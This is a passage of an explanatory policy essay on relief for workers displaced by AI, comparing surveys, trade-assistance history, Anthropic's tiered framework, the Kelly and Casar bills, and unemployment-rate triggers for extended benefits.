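- Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed workers in Spain. Those who worried about technology were hardly more likely to want compensation, but they did want the government to slow the technology down.

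These studies don't really conflict. A billing clerk who fears for her job might support higher taxes on the rich and also dislike a flat payment that replaces only a small part of her wage. She might also reasonably think that keeping her job would be better than either.

Warning people about AI may do little to build support for relief. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang gave people information about automation and found that it had little effect on the policies they supported. Actual layoffs could have a stronger effect, as they did in the trade studies.

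### Support before and after the bill

In an October 2026 poll, nearly 80% of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. That is encouraging for supporters of relief, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the four rules, because someone could give that answer and want stronger unemployment insurance, a basic income, retraining or a ban on AI layoffs. The result also doesn't show how much people would pay for that protection.

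In a 2017 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, about 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers displaced by AI. Fewer than half of those supporters, or less than a quarter of everyone surveyed, said they would pay higher taxes themselves to fund it. About 80% of the supporters thought that companies benefiting from AI should pay more. The 48% figure is hard to interpret because the question described a payment to displaced workers as a "universal" income.

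Dolan (2025) reports in *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* that Americans broadly support redistribution when its costs are hidden or fall on a small, wealthy minority. Mankiw's undergraduates were also reacting to a visible cost when they objected to the universal plan's higher taxes.

This helps explain why Bores, Sanders and Wyden all proposed to charge AI companies, their owners or the operators of data centres. Such taxes may be good policy, but they also let politicians promise relief without asking most voters for money. If the revenue falls short, the government has to raise other taxes or cut the payments, as Alaska did when oil prices fell.

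Any-cause relief has a political advantage because it costs much less. In the earlier illustration with 4 million job losses, it cost about $109 per adult, while the universal payment cost about $11,800 before tax. Most people would receive a $12,000 payment in return, but the responses of Mankiw's students suggest that many would look at the tax first.

### "Burial insurance"

Unions helped create Trade Adjustment Assistance and later came to despise it. David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed a version in 1954 to a government commission on trade, which rejected it 16 to 1. Kennedy took up the idea, which helped him win the support of organised labour in 1960. Unions would accept lower tariffs, and in return the government would look after workers who lost their jobs as a result.

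Officials approved nobody in the programme's early years. By the 1970s unions were calling it "burial insurance" because it offered a small payment after a job was lost, when members wanted the government to save the job. Unions still generally defended the programme, but they put more effort into fighting imports.

Businesses and conservatives disliked the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme. Some called it a waste of money, and others feared it would grow into a larger welfare state for all workers. The people who used it were poorly placed to defend it, because workers who lose their jobs often lose touch with the union and colleagues who might have organised a campaign. When the programme came up for renewal in 2022, Congress let it lapse.

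Relief for workers displaced by AI could face the same problem. An employee will usually care more about keeping her job than about what happens if she loses it, and her union will probably bargain over how the employer uses AI before it campaigns for better benefits. Leibenluft also warns that politicians used trade assistance as an excuse to avoid policies that might have prevented job losses. Unions would have good reason to be suspicious if AI companies offered to fund relief in exchange for lighter regulation.

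Hertel-Fernandez's proposal to let unions run unemployment benefits would give unions more reason to defend the programme. The conflict between saving jobs and compensating people for losing them would remain, but unions would have members with a stake in each.

### Whether better-paid workers would help

Leibenluft thinks AI could produce a broader coalition than trade did. Imports mainly hurt factory workers in particular towns, whereas AI might threaten programmers, lawyers and managers across the country. These people vote, donate to campaigns and know how to reach legislators. He hopes their fear of losing work will create support for better benefits for all displaced workers, with any extra help for AI losses added to those benefits.

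The European surveys give this some support, since the link between automation risk and demand for redistribution was stronger among people with higher incomes. Well-paid workers also face a large fall in income when they lose a job. However, those who have plenty of savings or expect to find work quickly may not feel they need the government's help.

American unemployment insurance gives well-paid workers little reason to care about it. A software developer earning $2,500 a week in Florida would receive at most $275, or 11% of her pay. Wyden's proposal would set the maximum benefit at no less than two-thirds of the average weekly wage. In a state where that average was $1,200, she would receive at least $800, or 32% of her pay. Korpi and Palme would probably have approved, because she would then have more to lose if legislators cut the programme.

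Higher caps cost more, though, and the extra money goes to people who earned well. Maria's benefit would not change if the cap rose from $800 to $1,000. A legislator who wanted to help the poorest displaced workers might think a higher cap is a bad use of money, but could still accept it if it persuaded better-paid voters to support the whole system.

Better-paid workers could also use their influence to get relief only for themselves. A professional association might find it easier to win a special fund for programmers displaced by AI than to reform unemployment insurance in every state. In 1973 President Nixon proposed phasing out trade assistance in favour of more generous unemployment benefits for all workers. A year later Congress expanded trade assistance instead, as part of a deal over trade.

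## Preparing for small and large job losses

The best eligibility rule also depends on how many people AI displaces and for how long. Sperling contrasts "jarring job disruption for millions of workers" with an "actual marginalization of humans in the workforce". Some forecasters he mentions, including Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, expect AI to add jobs overall, as earlier technologies did. In that case, a displaced worker mainly needs money until the next job. If the forecasters are wrong, there may be no next job. Legislators have to write the rules before they know which will happen.

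### Past pay or a common floor

Unemployment insurance bases benefits on workers' old wages because their mortgages and other bills depend on those wages. If a worker is likely to find similar work within six months, it makes sense to help her keep her house until then. After three years without work, her old wage is a poor guide to what she could earn now, and it is harder to justify paying a former software developer several times as much as a former cleaner. Benefits tied to past pay also give nothing to graduates who never found a first job, a group that would grow if AI kept reducing hiring.

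Anthropic therefore suggests that if displacement lasts for years, benefits should gradually move towards a common floor. In this invented example, they start at half of a worker's past pay, with no cap, and reach $250 a week after two years.

| Worker | Old weekly pay | Benefit at first | Halfway through the change | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time cleaner | $300 | $150 | $200 | $250 |
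| Maria | $800 | $400 | $325 | $250 |
| Software developer | $2,500 | $1,250 | $750 | $250 |

The weekly cost for all three falls from $1,800 to $750, even though the cleaner's benefit rises. The developer loses the most, which could weaken better-paid workers' support for the system. But many of these workers would expect to be back at work long before their benefits reached the floor.

Marinescu adds that the usual worry that generous benefits discourage work matters less when jobs are scarce. If ten people are looking for ten jobs and one stops looking, an employer may be left with a vacancy. If 50 people are looking for ten jobs and ten of them stop, employers can still fill every job, provided the other 40 have the right skills.

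### Marinescu's two programmes

Marinescu's 2025 plan tries to prepare for both small and large job losses by running two programmes together. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, all for a limited time. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount of cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If AI caused only a brief rise in unemployment, the insurance would provide most of the relief. If jobs became scarce across the whole economy, the government could raise the dividend until it provided a basic income.

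The insurance requires officials to determine whether AI caused a worker's job loss, but Marinescu's abstract doesn't specify how. They could investigate each layoff, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did, or accept anyone laid off from an occupation listed as exposed to AI.

The dividend would make up little of what a worker lost if the test wrongly excluded her. At $100 a month, the dividend would pay Maria $600 over six months. An extra 26 weeks of unemployment benefits at $440 a week would have been worth $11,440.

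If AI displaced tens of millions of workers, the government would have good reason to raise the dividend and also to drop the test from the insurance, since the test could by then cost more than it saved.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework recommends different policies for each of three levels of unemployment. Anthropic is an AI company and has a financial interest in which policies governments adopt.

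| Unemployment | Main support | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts | Displaced workers in lower-paid jobs, trainees and eventually all working-age adults |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits and payments for basic needs | Unemployed workers, including some who have run out of benefits or never found a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Longer and broader income support, possibly including a basic income | A large share of the workforce, possibly everyone |

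The investment accounts build on those the federal government already starts with a deposit for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults starting work and people in the most exposed occupations, then to everyone of working age. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies.

Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. If the government put $1,000 in Maria's account and it grew by 7% a year, she would have about $1,400 after five years, which is less than two weeks of her old pay.

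The payments for basic needs would go to people who had used up their unemployment insurance and to new graduates who could document a long search for work. People who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as healthcare or child care, could get more. In the highest tier, the payments would also cover people who had some work but not enough. Anthropic lists basic income and public wealth funds as candidates for that tier but does not yet endorse either.

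The highest tier has no definite starting point. American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. In today's labour force of roughly 170 million, the difference between those rates would be about 17 million unemployed people.

Anthropic also warns that some early measures could do harm later by making income depend on having a job when there are too few jobs. It would still keep wage insurance in the highest tier, with higher caps and longer payments, though wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find work.

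Anthropic's commercial interest is most relevant to the timing of taxes on AI. The framework includes levies on AI use only at the highest tier, as one possible source of revenue. At 5% unemployment, Anthropic instead favours tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy staff when they adopt AI. These credits would make its own product cheaper to introduce.

Other parts of the framework would burden the company. The company supports requirements for AI companies to report how customers use their models, and at 10% unemployment it would accept government rules that slow displacement if they applied to every company. Its case for longer unemployment benefits also relies on outside research, so a government could accept that advice and still tax AI much earlier.

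### The Kelly bill and other American plans

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax the industry without waiting for high unemployment. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three new taxes, on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies. The money would go into a fund that starts with $30 billion from the Treasury and repays that amount over time.

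The Make AI Work for Americans Act would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of past wages for 26 weeks. Workers appear to qualify under the ordinary unemployment insurance rules, without having to show that AI caused their job loss. In Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton describes the beneficiaries as people who lose work "through no fault of their own". Press coverage of Kelly's 2025 plan described a narrower benefit, for workers displaced by AI.

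Maria would get $600 a week, $160 more than the $440 she might expect now. Over 26 weeks the increase comes to $4,160. If every worker cost the fund that much and it paid for nothing else, the first $30 billion would cover about 7.2 million people. But the fund would also support small businesses and paid service jobs that lead to careers requiring human judgement or physical presence. A graduate who could not claim unemployment benefits might be able to take one of those jobs. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

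A House bill from August would create jobs instead of paying benefits. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a new agency would fund work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. A tax on large AI companies would pay for it, at a rate that rises with unemployment. The rising rate would bring in more money when more people needed jobs, but AI companies would also pay more in a recession they had not caused.

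Casar's bill would tax companies that run open-weight models (AI models anyone can download) only if they use the models to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to judge why an employer uses AI, which is another form of the cause test.

Equitable Growth's broader plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), published in November, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses does not excuse a failure to adopt policies that could help workers today. The organisation's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that current unemployment insurance rules would exclude millions of people whom AI might affect. Equitable Growth calls for both income support and help with finding work if disruption is large-scale, because the evidence favours keeping people attached to the labour market.

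The Argument makes a similar case for preparing without guessing who will need help. Congress might have subsidised radiologists' wages or retraining, for example, and then found that they didn't need the help. Or it might design a programme for young workers just before AI begins to displace mid-career workers. Support that expands automatically for anyone who loses a job avoids this problem, as long as it expands at the right time.

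### When a trigger would have fired

The United States already has a programme, dating from 1970, that triggers longer unemployment benefits. Anthropic notes that the trigger can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. A new trigger could have the same problem if legislators set it too high.

The table applies five triggers to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised national unemployment rates. Senator Wyden's bill would allow 52 weeks of benefits at 8.5% unemployment, and Anthropic's middle tier begins at roughly 10%. The economist Claudia Sahm devised the last trigger to detect recessions early.

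| Trigger | Recession that began in December 2007 | Recession that began in February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 8.5% | March 2009 | April 2020 |
| Its three-month average reaches 8.5% | April 2009 | May 2020 |
| Unemployment reaches 10% | October 2009 | April 2020 |
| Its three-month average reaches 10% | Never | May 2020 |
| Its three-month average rises half a point above its low of the past year | February 2008 | April 2020 |

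An automatic trigger for relief at 8.5% unemployment would have been slower than Congress in both 2008 and 2020. Congress added 13 weeks of benefits in June 2008, nine months before unemployment reached 8.5% in March 2009. By then employers had cut more than five million jobs. In 2020 Congress passed the $600 supplement on 27 March, six weeks before the government published April's unemployment rate.

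An automatic rule would have been more useful later on, when it would have kept the emergency benefits going. In 2010 Congress let them lapse several times, once for about seven weeks, while unemployment was above 9%.

The Sahm rule would have signaled a recession more than a year before unemployment reached 8.5%. It also gives false alarms, as it did in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. A false alarm would cost little if it added only a few weeks of benefits, because most claimants would find work before using them.

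A government could also add weeks of benefits gradually as unemployment rises. If benefits had grown steadily from 26 weeks at 5% unemployment to 52 weeks at 8.5%, workers would have had about eight extra weeks by August 2008 and 17 by that December.

New claims for unemployment insurance give a faster warning because the government publishes them every week. In March 2020 they jumped from under 300,000 to about three million in one week. But claims don't count unemployed people who don't apply, and in 2026 they have not risen along with unemployment.

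The existing programme can also stop paying extra benefits too early when job losses last. One version of its trigger requires a state's unemployment rate to be at least 6.5% and at least a tenth higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. If AI pushed unemployment to 9% and held it there, the extra benefits would stop after about two years because the rate would no longer be higher than in either of the previous two years.

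### Job losses the unemployment rate misses

The unemployment rate counts only people who are out of work and looking for a job. In a town where 950 people have jobs and 50 are looking, unemployment is 5%. If AI then eliminates 40 jobs, the rate rises to 9% if all 40 workers look for new ones, enough to set off a trigger at 8.5%, but only to about 5.2% if they all stop looking.

| What the 40 people do | Employed | Looking for work | Unemployment rate |
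|---|---|---|---|
| All look for work | 910 | 90 | 9.0% |
| Half look and half give up | 910 | 70 | 7.1% |
| All give up or retire | 910 | 50 | 5.2% |
| All find other jobs at lower pay | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |

Only the first row meets the trigger. The town would also fail to meet it if employers laid nobody off but didn't replace 40 people who retired, and local graduates stayed in college because they saw no openings. Freelancers' lost work may not be counted either, since someone who goes from ten clients to three is still counted as employed.

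A national trigger can also miss heavy losses in a few occupations. If all 6.1 million clerical and administrative workers in the Brookings estimate lost their jobs and looked for work, unemployment would rise from 4.1% to about 7.7%, still below the 8.5% trigger.

Besides unemployment, Anthropic would watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and workers' share of national income. Each has its own problems. Participation falls as the population ages, for example, and average wages can rise when employers lay off their lowest-paid staff. A trigger that required every signal to worsen would fire even later than one that used unemployment alone, while a trigger that required only one signal to worsen would produce more false alarms.

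A trigger for particular occupations might detect losses among clerks or programmers sooner. But officials would have to decide each claimant's occupation, and people from other occupations would wait longer for the same help.

### Changing the rules in time

High unemployment does not show whether job losses are permanent. In April 2020 unemployment passed every earlier postwar peak, but it fell to 6.7% by December. After the previous recession, it stayed at 9% or more for about two and a half years. A government could reasonably have concluded in 2011 that many of those jobs were gone for good, yet unemployment was around 3.5% by late 2019. A permanent basic income triggered by either episode would have been a response to a temporary problem.

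Waiting for proof that job losses are permanent can also harm workers. If a government extended benefits by 26 weeks and then took another year to decide, some people would spend half of that year without benefits. Anthropic's payments for basic needs would help because they could start when unemployment insurance ran out, before anyone had decided whether the old jobs were coming back.

Extra weeks of unemployment insurance are easier to withdraw than a universal payment, because each worker's claim expires anyway. Even so, a claimant could have 15 weeks left when unemployment dips from 8.5% to 8.4%. The U.S. Senate text of Wyden's bill has a section on what happens to claimants' remaining weeks when a state's period of extended benefits ends. Adding and removing weeks gradually would also help, because that dip would remove less than one week under the schedule above.

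Withdrawing a larger Digital Dividend would affect everyone at once. Some people might have retired or cut their hours because they were receiving it, and Britain's cut to winter fuel payments shows how angry people can get about losing much smaller sums. Alaska's experience suggests the opposite risk, that legislators would cut the dividend when they needed the money, even if jobs were still scarce. Legislators could write the conditions for both increases and cuts into the original law, though a later legislature could change them.

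States also need computers and staff that can carry out new rules, which many lacked in 2020. Anthropic wants faster processing and immediate checks of claimants' identities and of whether they have filed in more than one state. States could use these improvements in any recession, so they don't have to wait for agreement about AI.

One argument for starting Marinescu's dividend while unemployment is low is that a register and payment system for everyone takes time to build. A government that already paid everyone $10 a month could raise the amount without building anything new. But paying 265 million adults $10 a month would cost about $31.8 billion a year, more than the $28.8 billion that any-cause relief cost in the earlier comparison. A government could save that money by building the register without paying anyone, but people would then have little reason to keep their bank details up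 to date.
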